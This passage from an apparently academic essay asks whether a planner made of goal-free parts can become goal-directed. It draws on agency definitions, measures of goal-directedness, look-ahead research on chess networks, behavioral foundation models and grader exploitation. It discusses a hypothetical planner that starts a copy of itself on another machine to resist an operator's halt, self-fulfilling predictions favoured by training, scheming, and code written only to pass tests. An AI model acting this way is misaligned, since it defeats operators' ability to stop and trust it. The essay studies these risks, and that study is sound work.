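These results describe a forecaster that maximises its score by taking its own influence into account, but it isn't obvious that training produces one. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that by default a prediction machine would treat itself like any other object in its world model. That model might include a box on somebody's desk that makes good predictions, without the machine treating the box's next prediction as something it can choose. Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models, and that a network is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to model the machine that makes them.

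Lukas Finnveden argued that if a machine's predictions affect the data its makers then train it on, training will favour versions that happen to find self-fulfilling answers, because those answers come true. He agreed that the machine probably won't behave this way if its makers train it only on data it can't affect and then stop training it. Demski pointed out that self-fulfilling predictions can arise even if the machine doesn't search for them. Someone who usually does what the machine predicts becomes more predictable, the machine learns the new pattern, and the person's habits become even more regular.

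Max H's planner could have this problem if its builders keep training the world model while the planner is in use. Suppose deliveries from supermarket Y are hard to predict, and training counts the model's errors only on orders that the program places. If a version of the model always predicts that Y has no free slots, the search will choose other supermarkets, and the error will never appear in the data. Training would then favour that version over one whose forecasts for Y are unbiased but often wrong.

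A well-known remedy is to have the system predict as if nobody will ever read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, achieve this with occasional "erasures". Most of the time people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On a few randomly chosen occasions an automatic process hides the answer, waits to see what happens and rewards the system for accuracy. The reward is

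R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score for answer o when the true value is F. Only hidden answers earn anything, and a hidden answer can't influence people, so the system does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it.

The remedy reduces accuracy somewhat. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 and was predicted to earn 6 ended up with 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The method also fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second system of the same kind the same question, because the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's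 answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

For a planner, the equivalent would be to choose some actions without using the world model, carry them out, and train the model only on the results. This would remove the reward for avoiding supermarket Y, but it would also mean clicking more or less at random on live websites. Training on a fixed set of recorded outcomes is easier, and the model can't influence those either, but its predictions won't reflect later changes to the websites.

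### Builders who close the loop

Even if builders can solve all of these problems, they may not want to. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both at making money and at thinking.

The economic argument starts with the delay that human review causes. If review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. The faster the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the reviewer. The reviewer may also stop being useful. When people and chess programs played as teams, strong human players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. People also mostly want results rather than advice, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than have excellent directions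 to it.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose an engineer needs to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. Testing at random temperatures would take about a thousand tests. If the engineer always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten are enough, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Learning to grip with a robot arm is harder, because random movements almost never end with the arm gripping anything. A data set of random movements therefore contains almost no successes to learn from, while an arm that can try things out can build on its best attempt so far. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, reached professional level at Go by learning from records of human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

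Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also leaves out safety, since a buyer who can't tell whether an agent will use its extra options well may prefer a system without them.

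Most of the examples are about how people train a system, not what it does afterwards. A developer can let a network pick its own training examples, then freeze it and use it only to answer questions. Having had some control over its data wouldn't give the network goals in the outside world. Gwern acknowledges that Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency.

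The evidence so far supports Gwern's view of what people would build. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, which wait for a question and answer it, but thought Gwern was proving right in the end because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Companies have continued to build agents since then. Researchers created the 2025 tests of persistence and adaptability because they want to forecast how well agents will do long tasks alone, and by 2026 agents that write software and operate websites for their users are ordinary commercial products.

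Another participant in the same discussion made a point that supports Karnofsky. Earlier writers had imagined that an AI told to fill a cauldron might flood the room to be completely sure it was full. The participant noted that ChatGPT interprets most requests sensibly, and expected a robot built on a similar model to fill the cauldron, leave the room dry and stop if asked. He added that worries about deception and power-seeking remained. Karnofsky and Gwern were therefore each partly right, Karnofsky about where the ability would come from and Gwern about what people would do with it.

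This record is evidence about what builders do, since connecting a language model to a browser gives the combined system a task to pursue but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The halting argument would still apply if someone kept a planner's parts free of goals, though few people might do so. porby, who sees goal-agnostic models as a foundation for building safer agents, doesn't expect to prevent people from turning such models into agents and doesn't think anyone should try.

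The two routes to goals coincide when developers train the combined system on its results. For example, a pruning heuristic might at first have learned only to predict what skilled planners would do, and get its target from the user at each call. If the developers notice that the program often fails in the last few steps, they might begin to reward the heuristic whenever a whole task succeeds. This is the kind of distant reward that porby and Soares both expect to produce goals that nobody chose, and it would be training the component that selects every action.

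## How goal-directedness is defined and what tests of trained networks have found

Testing whether training has given a pruning heuristic a goal requires a definition of what counts as having one. Both premises of the halting argument depend on that definition. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several definitions precise enough to calculate with, and others have looked for planning inside trained networks.

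### Explaining a system by its goals

Much of this work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, an observer works from the laws of physics and the system's construction. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and asks what such an agent would do. Dennett holds that crediting a system with goals is right to the extent that it helps to predict the system's behavior.

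Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits a game-playing program. The mechanical description of AlphaGo's move-choosing network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, even when the network plays without a tree search.

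Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. A *device* follows a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* chooses outputs that serve a goal. An observer who starts with even odds watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the average probability that the goal-based descriptions assign to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the rule-based ones. The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The rule-based descriptions treat the triangle as a device whose next move can depend only on what is in front of it and on its last move. The goal-based ones treat it as an agent that could be heading for any of the four balloons and can make mistakes. The figures below are −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so a lower figure means a better fit.

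| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of about 6.9 makes "agent" roughly 940 times as likely as "device".

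The triangle that switched balloons resembles a planner with a user-supplied objective. Its agent score is 30.3 if the observer allows for changes of goal. If the observer assumes a single goal throughout, the score is 92.1 and the triangle looks like a device. Similarly, someone watching a planner serve many users would find no goal if they looked for a single one behind all its behaviour, but would keep finding goals if they expected a new one with each request.

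This method uses only what a system actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that it could therefore wrongly classify a lucky accident as an agent, such as a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they choose actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

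Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese to the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse is an agent, it starts choosing left. It also does so if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, since choosing left then usually takes it right.

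The method can also separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The experimenter arranges for the cheese to arrive regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

Operators could use the same method to test whether a planner has a separate goal of staying on. They would arrange for the groceries to arrive whether or not the planner is running, then change how it can be stopped and see whether its plans change. If they don't, the operators would know that the planner stays on only to get the groceries, not for its own sake. It would still be no easier to halt during a normal request, when the groceries do depend on it.

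Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues hold that a network trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its parameters are frozen, but that the training process is.

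Max H's planner can adapt without retraining. Its world model takes observations as input, so if a shop changes what a button does and the page shows the change, the world model can predict the new result and the search can choose another button. The whole program is an agent by this definition once it has an evaluation function. A very capable pruning heuristic may also be an agent, because it too reads the description of the page and can stop proposing the changed button.

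A defender of the halting argument might reply that the search only tries to get high scores for *predicted* states, and so isn't trying to influence the real world. An example from Kenton and colleagues counts against this reply. Earlier researchers had worried that a system recommending articles might push users towards extreme opinions, because people who hold them click more predictably. They suggested rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. But if developers fit that model to records of how users reacted to past recommendations, a change in how people respond will change the model's predictions, and then the recommendations. The system therefore still adapts to how it can influence people. A planner's world model is useful only if it follows the real world this closely, so a search over its predictions is also aimed at the real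 world.

### A goal that no part has

Kenton and colleagues also analyse the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems in which a goal belongs to a combination of parts rather than to any single part. The critic estimates the reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose that going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings 3. The critic reports these numbers and the actor goes right. If left later comes to bring 5, the critic learns this and changes its estimate, and the actor switches to left. Had the critic's estimates stayed the same, the actor would have kept going right, because it responds only to the critic. In symbols, if Q(A) is the critic's estimate for the chosen action A, and R is the reward that follows, the two parts maximise

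- actor: Q(A)
- critic: −(R − Q(A))².

The actor aims to follow the critic's estimates, and the critic aims to make them accurate. A critic that correctly predicts a reward of 1 meets its aim as well as one that correctly predicts 5. Together, the two aim to make R large, although neither part has that aim by itself.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that this design could mislead a formal analysis of incentives. If the analyst treats the critic as the only agent, the mathematics implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward, which is plainly wrong in practice. If the analyst treats the actor and critic as a single agent, the analysis shows the incentive to influence the reward.

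Someone who inspected a planner's parts one at a time could make the same mistake. The comparison is imperfect because the actor and the critic have small aims of their own, whereas a premise of the halting argument is that the parts have none. But under this definition, the planner's world model also has a small aim if its training counts as part of the model, because it is trained for accuracy, as the critic is. Such an aim seems harmless as long as the model's predictions can't influence the data used to score them in training.

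### A measure of goal-directedness

A definition that only sorts systems into agents and non-agents can't show that one planner is more goal-directed than another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. The idea is to predict a system's choices on the assumption that it is pursuing a certain utility function U, more or less competently, and to ask how much better those predictions are than random guesses:

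MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π is the policy that the system actually follows, D is one of its decisions, Pa_D is what it can observe when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. The predictions are the policies in the set Π_U, which contains the most random policy for each average utility the system could achieve. The predictions therefore require no assumptions about the system beyond the average utility it achieves under U.

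Take a single choice between two options, worth +1 and −1, and a system that chooses the better one 90% of the time. The policies in Π_U choose the better option with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β represents competence, and a β of 0 gives a coin toss. The most accurate prediction has β = ln 3, which gives 3/(3 + 1/3) = 0.9. The score is then

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

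The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms. Other success rates give these scores:

| How often the system takes the better option | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A system that takes the better option only 10% of the time also scores 0.37 nats. Its behavior is as predictable from U as that of the system that takes the better option 90% of the time, and its failures are no more likely to be accidental than the other system's successes. Scores add across independent decisions, so six choices at 90% each give about 2.2 nats.

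MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where a player has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the player's moves more random, its score on the measure fell towards zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction. The player still behaved optimally, but its score for the true objective went down, because easy success is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it. By the same reasoning, a planner that gets groceries delivered by six o'clock for under £20 shows stronger evidence of goal-directedness than one that gets them delivered at some point in the week.

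### The planner's score

To apply the measure to Max H's planner, suppose the pruning heuristic P has to choose between ordering from supermarket X and supermarket Y. Half of the users supply an evaluation function E that rewards an order from X, and the other half supply one that rewards an order from Y. 90% of the time, P chooses the supermarket that E rewards.

P scores zero for the fixed objective "order from Y" because it chooses Y in 90% of one half of the requests and 10% of the other half, or 50% overall. It also scores zero for "order from X" and for any other utility function that depends only on which shop gets the order. But if every user wants Y, P orders from Y 90% of the time and scores 0.37 for "order from Y".

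This doesn't quite prove that the heuristic has no goal and that only the whole program has one. Once E is fixed, P still makes the choice, so the 0.37 is as much P's score as the program's. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions shows fully only if the utility function can refer to the instruction. With the utility function "the order is from the shop that E rewards", P scores 0.37 across all users. It has no standing preference for either shop, but a strong tendency to do whatever E rewards, which porby would call a conditional preference.

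MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. P's proposals, the world model's predictions and E's scores have no effect on deliveries unless other code acts on them, so each part on its own scores zero for getting groceries delivered. When the joining code connects the parts to a browser, the program can score well above zero. So by this measure, parts that aren't goal-directed toward an outcome can form a program that is, and the premise that they don't cohere into something goal-directed is false of a planner with a working evaluation function.

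The halting argument could still hold if a planner can pursue groceries without pursuing its own survival. The measure can also test for pursuit of survival, using a utility function that depends only on whether the program is still running. The planner scores zero if its choices keep the program running no more often than chance.

But this depends on the situation, as a further theorem implies. Let MEG_T be the score under whichever utility function over the outcome T fits the system's behaviour best. If a decision D can affect T only through some intermediate state S, then

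MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

Suppose an operator is about to stop the grocery search before it reaches the checkout. The planner can choose whether to start a copy of itself on another machine, and the choice affects the delivery only by determining whether a copy is running. If the planner starts the copy in 90% of such cases, it scores 0.37 for getting the groceries and, by the theorem, at least as much for keeping a copy running. MacDermott and colleagues call such an intermediate state a *pseudo-terminal goal*, because the system behaves as if it wanted that state for its own sake. An operator trying to stop the program would face the same obstacle whether the planner wanted a running copy for its own sake or only to get the groceries. The experiment that delivers the groceries regardless could distinguish these cases, but only by changing the situation.

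The measure has other limits, most of which its inventors list. The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input trivially gets the maximum score for producing its own outputs, while a system with a goal the researcher left out may get a low score. The score also covers only the situations that came up, so two nearly identical systems can score very differently if one different choice at the start leads them into different situations. Calculating it requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical outside small simulations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internal workings could avoid some of these problems, but in 2024 they considered that research to be at an early stage.

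### Looking ahead inside a chess network

One of the best-studied cases is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine designed like AlphaZero, so its network serves as a pruning heuristic for a tree search. The network also plays well without the search, rated over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) investigated whether it does so by recognising familiar patterns or by working out future moves.

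They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network could solve but a weaker version couldn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook then checkmates from h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move that follows. If the network looks ahead, its calculations about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

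Jenner and colleagues could test this because the network has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares at each of its 15 layers. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square that the player's *next* move would reach (h4 in the example) cut the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, excluding the square of the first move and any square they had altered.

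They found two more signs of look-ahead:

- One of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting just this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, cut the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- A simple classifier that read the network's internal numbers could predict the player's next move but one with 92% accuracy, counting the opponent's reply as a move. On a copy of the network with random parameters, it managed 15%.

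A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), identified further attention heads that take part.

This is good evidence that training can produce look-ahead in a network whose designers didn't program it in. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they chose unusually difficult positions, and that they showed that the network follows one line of play but did not show that it compares several and picks the best.

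### When the look-ahead loses

A network can also look ahead correctly and then not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) extended a technique for seeing which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped calculating at a given layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at some layer but not in its final output. In 45.6% of these "forgotten puzzles", as they call them, the winning line ends in checkmate.

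The look-ahead was still working in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, the square of the later move again had an unusually large effect, and a classifier identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved. The errors seemed to come from the last few layers, which increasingly favour safe moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best version of the adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

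The network was not trained to show this caution in the forgotten positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran these positions through the search that produces the network's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The preference for safety is probably a habit that helps in ordinary games and that the network also applies where it does harm.

A planner's pruning heuristic could have such habits too, steering the search away from certain kinds of action even though nobody asked for this and the heuristic has no goal in any strong sense. Leela's full engine does recover the forgotten moves if it searches for long enough, but the last layer increases the computation this takes. Similarly, a user whose evaluation function rewards a bold plan might get one only after a longer search.

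The results also give some reason to doubt that looking inside a network will solve the problems of judging it by its behaviour. Anyone who found Leela's look-ahead and assumed it determined the move would have predicted the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle.

Researchers have found internal planning in networks that play Sokoban as well as in those that play chess. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get stuck for good by pushing one into a corner. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of these networks by Bush and colleagues (2025) and by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which the planning had a causal effect on the moves, as it did in chess. Bush and colleagues studied a network trained by "model-free" reinforcement learning, meaning that its designers had not given it a model of the game to plan with. But Sandmann and colleagues also cite Nikankin and colleagues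 (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than the general method one might expect. Doing well on a task that seems to need planning is therefore not enough to show that a network plans.

### A search is not yet a goal of its own

These experiments partly confirm Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 prediction that training can produce a search inside a network. But their definition of a learned optimizer also requires the network to compare possibilities by an objective it represents internally, and the look-ahead experiments on Leela don't show that Leela does this.

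Even if a network does compare possibilities, the objective it uses might not be its own. Leela's network has no input for an objective, so whatever its look-ahead serves must come from training. In a planner, a search inside the heuristic could instead be using E, the user's objective. A builder could check this by changing E while keeping the situation the same. Suppose a classifier can read the heuristic's intended next steps from its internal numbers, as it can for Leela. If those steps lead to a purchase when E rewards a purchase, and stop at the price when E rewards finding the lowest price, the search is using E. If they lead to the order confirmation page in both cases, the heuristic has picked up a target of its own. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela a different objective, so their results can't show which is true of a planner.

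Leela's look-ahead is also narrow. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied takes only the current position as input, so it starts afresh on every move, and its look-ahead covers only chess moves. A component would have a reason to resist being halted only if it had a goal concerning something that a halt would prevent, and some understanding that it runs on a computer people can switch off.

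Some definitions of goal-directedness require this. Kenton and colleagues mention one by Richard Ngo that requires self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, and they note that it is much stronger than their own. Ngo's definition might suit the halting argument better than the measures that the grocery planner fails. A planner could be flexible enough to find another supermarket and still have no self-awareness, if its world model leaves out the program itself. The premise about coherence could then be true in Ngo's sense and false by MEG. Ensuring that it is true in his sense would mean limiting what the world model represents, and a builder who wants accurate predictions has a reason not to do that.

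### Language models as components

A builder today would probably use a language model as the pruning heuristic, and language models are harder to assess than a chess network. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. The researcher has to give it a task with outcomes outside the text. If the model fails, it may have lacked the skill, or it may have had the skill and not kept at the task. Only the second kind of failure counts against goal-directedness, so a test has to measure the skills separately.

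*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as models become more capable, their success on a task is weaker evidence that they have the objectives their developers intended, since a system with other objectives may behave well in order to serve them. A pruning heuristic's good record with users would therefore not show that it has no aim besides E. The paper also describes the current evidence for deliberate "AI scheming" as limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or knowledge of what happens inside the model.

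*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) takes a more practical approach, scoring a system's behaviour on five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. These come from American case law and philosophical accounts of intent. In its account, developers can adjust the result by giving a system more or less memory, planning and access to tools. But the paper leaves further validation of its test to future work. A low score would be weak evidence that a heuristic has no goals until someone shows that low-scoring systems also behave differently outside the test.

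## Whether the objective stays replaceable and the evaluation withstands search

A pruning heuristic that worked well for only one evaluation function would be of little use, even if it had no goals. Max H's design assumes that users can change the objective without changing the rest of the planner, and that they will want the plan with the highest score. The first assumption becomes harder to meet as developers make the planner faster, and the second as they make its search stronger.

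### Stored results go out of date

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a freely replaceable objective takes a great deal of computation. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. The updated version distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people could build a system for any goal they chose, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a finished system can switch between arbitrary goals. Millidge's argument is only about orthogonality at runtime, which a planner with a user-supplied objective needs.

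A planner that works out every answer from scratch can switch objectives easily, but it is slow. Developers can make it faster by giving up some of this flexibility. For the journey from the village to the city, suppose a network has learned from many past trips that the fastest route starting with a taxi takes 90 minutes and the fastest one starting with a bus takes 150. The program can then recommend the taxi by comparing two stored numbers, without searching. If the traveller now asks for the cheapest journey, those numbers are useless, because the relevant figures are £45 starting with a taxi and £18 starting with a bus. A search from scratch would still work, but somebody would have to retrain the network.

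Millidge calls this kind of shortcut *amortised* optimisation. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains that collecting solved problems and training a network on them takes a lot of resources, but the network then needs very little computation for each new answer.

AlphaZero's network is a shortcut of this sort, with winning at chess as the objective. In an online argument about whether AlphaZero really pursues its reward, one participant compared the network to a cache, a store of results that saves a program from computing them again. A cache is valid only for the function that filled it, and Go programmers have run into the same limit with their networks. A network trained only on wins and losses treats a win by half a point as equal to a win by fifty, so it is a poor guide to winning by as much as possible. KataGo and SAI, two programs that do better at this, both include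 the score in what the network learns.

The same can happen to a world model. Millidge points out that if developers train a whole system on one reward, it learns only the facts that matter for that reward, and nobody can recover the rest afterwards. A system trained on fast journeys might never learn what a ticket costs. Keeping the information that any user might need means storing a lot that the current user doesn't. Millidge therefore sees full replaceability as one end of a trade-off and expects most designs to fall elsewhere along it. He leaves open how steep the trade-off is for very capable systems, and the post contains no measurements.

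*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal for an AI with a separate world model and a hand-written search, considers a similar objection, that systems trained as a single unit will use computation more efficiently and become powerful first. The paper calls this plausible but replies that a system in separate parts should need less training data, because its builders have already supplied some of the structure. It also describes plans to speed up the search with learned heuristics that predict what the search would return, but such heuristics go out of date when the objective changes.

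### Rewards supplied at run time

Developers can avoid some of this cost by training a network on many objectives at once. In reinforcement learning, the result is called a behavioral foundation model. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) defines it as an agent that can produce a nearly optimal policy for any reward specified at test time, with no further training. The best-known method, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier published in 2021, uses *forward-backward representations*.

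The method starts from the *successor measure*, which records how much time a policy will spend in each state and gives later visits less weight. For a policy π that starts in state s₀ with action a₀, the measure of a set of states X is

M^π(s₀, a₀, X) = Σ_{t≥0} γᵗ P(s_{t+1} ∈ X | s₀, a₀, π),

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a robot can turn left or right. If it turns left, it passes through a hall and then stays in the kitchen, which gives the hall a weight of 1 and the kitchen 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. If it turns right, it stays in the garden, which gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

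These weights contain no reward. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes them as separating how the environment works from what the user wants, with the value of each action found by multiplying the two. If the kitchen is worth 10 and the garden 4, turning left scores 10 and turning right scores 8. If the user lowers the kitchen to 6, left scores 6 and right still scores 8, so the robot turns right without any retraining.

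In a realistic problem, the best policy after the first turn also depends on the reward, and there are far too many states and policies for a table. The forward-backward method therefore trains a family of policies π_z, each labelled by a short list of numbers z, along with two networks, F and B, whose product approximates the successor measure. To use a new reward r, the program computes

z_r = E[B(s) r(s)],

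an average over sample states s, and then takes the action a that maximises F(s, a, z_r)ᵀ z_r. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the user can specify the reward by labelling a sample of states with their values, typically no more than 10,000 of them.

Touati and Ollivier proved that the resulting policy is optimal for any reward if F and B represent the successor measure exactly, but trained networks only approximate it. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) adds that the z for the new task has to lie within the range of tasks sampled in training. Training therefore needs no particular reward but still has to cover a range of possible ones, which is why *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it only "pseudo reward-free".

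Meta's researchers used a version of the method to build Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body. It can take up a pose, follow a recorded movement or maximise a reward the user writes. Later work has widened the range of objectives. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026), for instance, extends the method beyond rewards that add up over time.

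These systems show that a network can store the results of past optimisation and still take its objective as an input. Max H's pruning heuristic would have to do something similar, since it receives the evaluation function with every call. The extra work Millidge describes is still necessary, but it happens in training, which has to cover many objectives instead of one. Developers have also done this only for small worlds. A behavioral foundation model learns one environment, such as a simulated body on a flat floor, whereas Max H's planner has to handle whatever people ask for in the real world.

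### Changing the prompt or the evaluator

Language models come closer to that range, and a user can redirect one by typing a different request. One reader of Millidge's post called this a limited kind of orthogonality, in which a model trained on human text is good at pursuing any goal people would plausibly have. The reader thought this was most true of models that had not also been trained on the results of their actions, though some of this flexibility probably survives such training.

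A user can also leave the model unchanged and change the program that scores its answers. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a search of this type, in which a language model proposes programs and a scoring function ranks them. All discovery happens while the model is in use, without training on the target problem.

Rohin Shah argued that networks were unlikely to contain a general search whose goal people could simply replace, because search uses far more computation than rules of thumb. Some years later, OpenAI released its o-series, models that work through a problem at length before answering. A critic on LessWrong called this ironic, since developers were now using huge amounts of computation on search with an easily replaced evaluator. Shah stood by his statement. He agreed that people could retarget such systems by changing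 the prompt or the evaluator, and said that this was already true of ordinary chatbots. He doubted that the first transformative AIs would have an explicitly represented goal inside the network that people could find and replace. He added that if retargeting from outside kept working all the way to superintelligence, alignment would turn out never to have been much of a problem.

His last remark assumes that the system does what the new prompt or evaluator specifies. A coding model may accept any request and still tend to write code that passes tests, because training rewarded that. Its objective would then be mostly but not fully replaceable, and users might not notice until the model wrote code that passed the tests without doing what they asked.

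### The highest score and the largest error

Even if a planner accepts any evaluation function, a strong search can find the places where the function is wrong. Suppose a shopper asks for the basket of groceries that saves the most money. For 9,999 baskets out of 10,000, the evaluation function gives the exact saving, which is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £10. For the remaining one, a shop has misplaced a decimal point, so the function reports a saving of £100, but the shop will cancel the order and the shopper will save nothing. The search draws baskets at random and returns the one with the highest score.

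| Baskets examined | Chance that the winner is a pricing mistake | Average real saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | £9.08 |
| 100 | 1.0% | £9.80 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | £9.04 |
| 10,000 | 63% | £3.68 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | less than 1p |

A little more search helps, because it finds better baskets that are correctly scored. After that, more search hurts, because the best correctly scored basket can hardly improve while the chance of including an incorrectly scored one keeps rising. The evaluation function is equally accurate in every row, and a spot check of 100 baskets would probably find no errors.

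This is an extreme case of the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. The curse is often mild. If true values and errors both follow bell curves of the same width, the chosen plan's true value is on average half its estimate, so searching further still finds better plans. The curse becomes severe when a few errors are much larger than any real difference between plans.

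Alex Turner, co-author of the retargetability theorem, and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that powerful planners would face the severe case. In the designs they consider, an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them. Because the actor looks only for high scores, it searches for inputs that exploit the grader's errors as readily as for good plans. It needn't tamper with any hardware, because the grader can be a formula that the system applies to imagined plans. If the grader is a simulated person who thinks about each plan for 5,000 years, some of the enormous number of possible plans will contain text that breaks that person's judgment and produces a huge score.

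They add that even a grader for a simple task, such as petting dogs or planting flowers, fails in the same way if the actor can search over everything that might happen in the world. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but not when the actor knows how the grader works and targets its weak points. Max H's planner has this structure. It also has a second source of errors, because the search can favour a plan whose result W predicts too optimistically.

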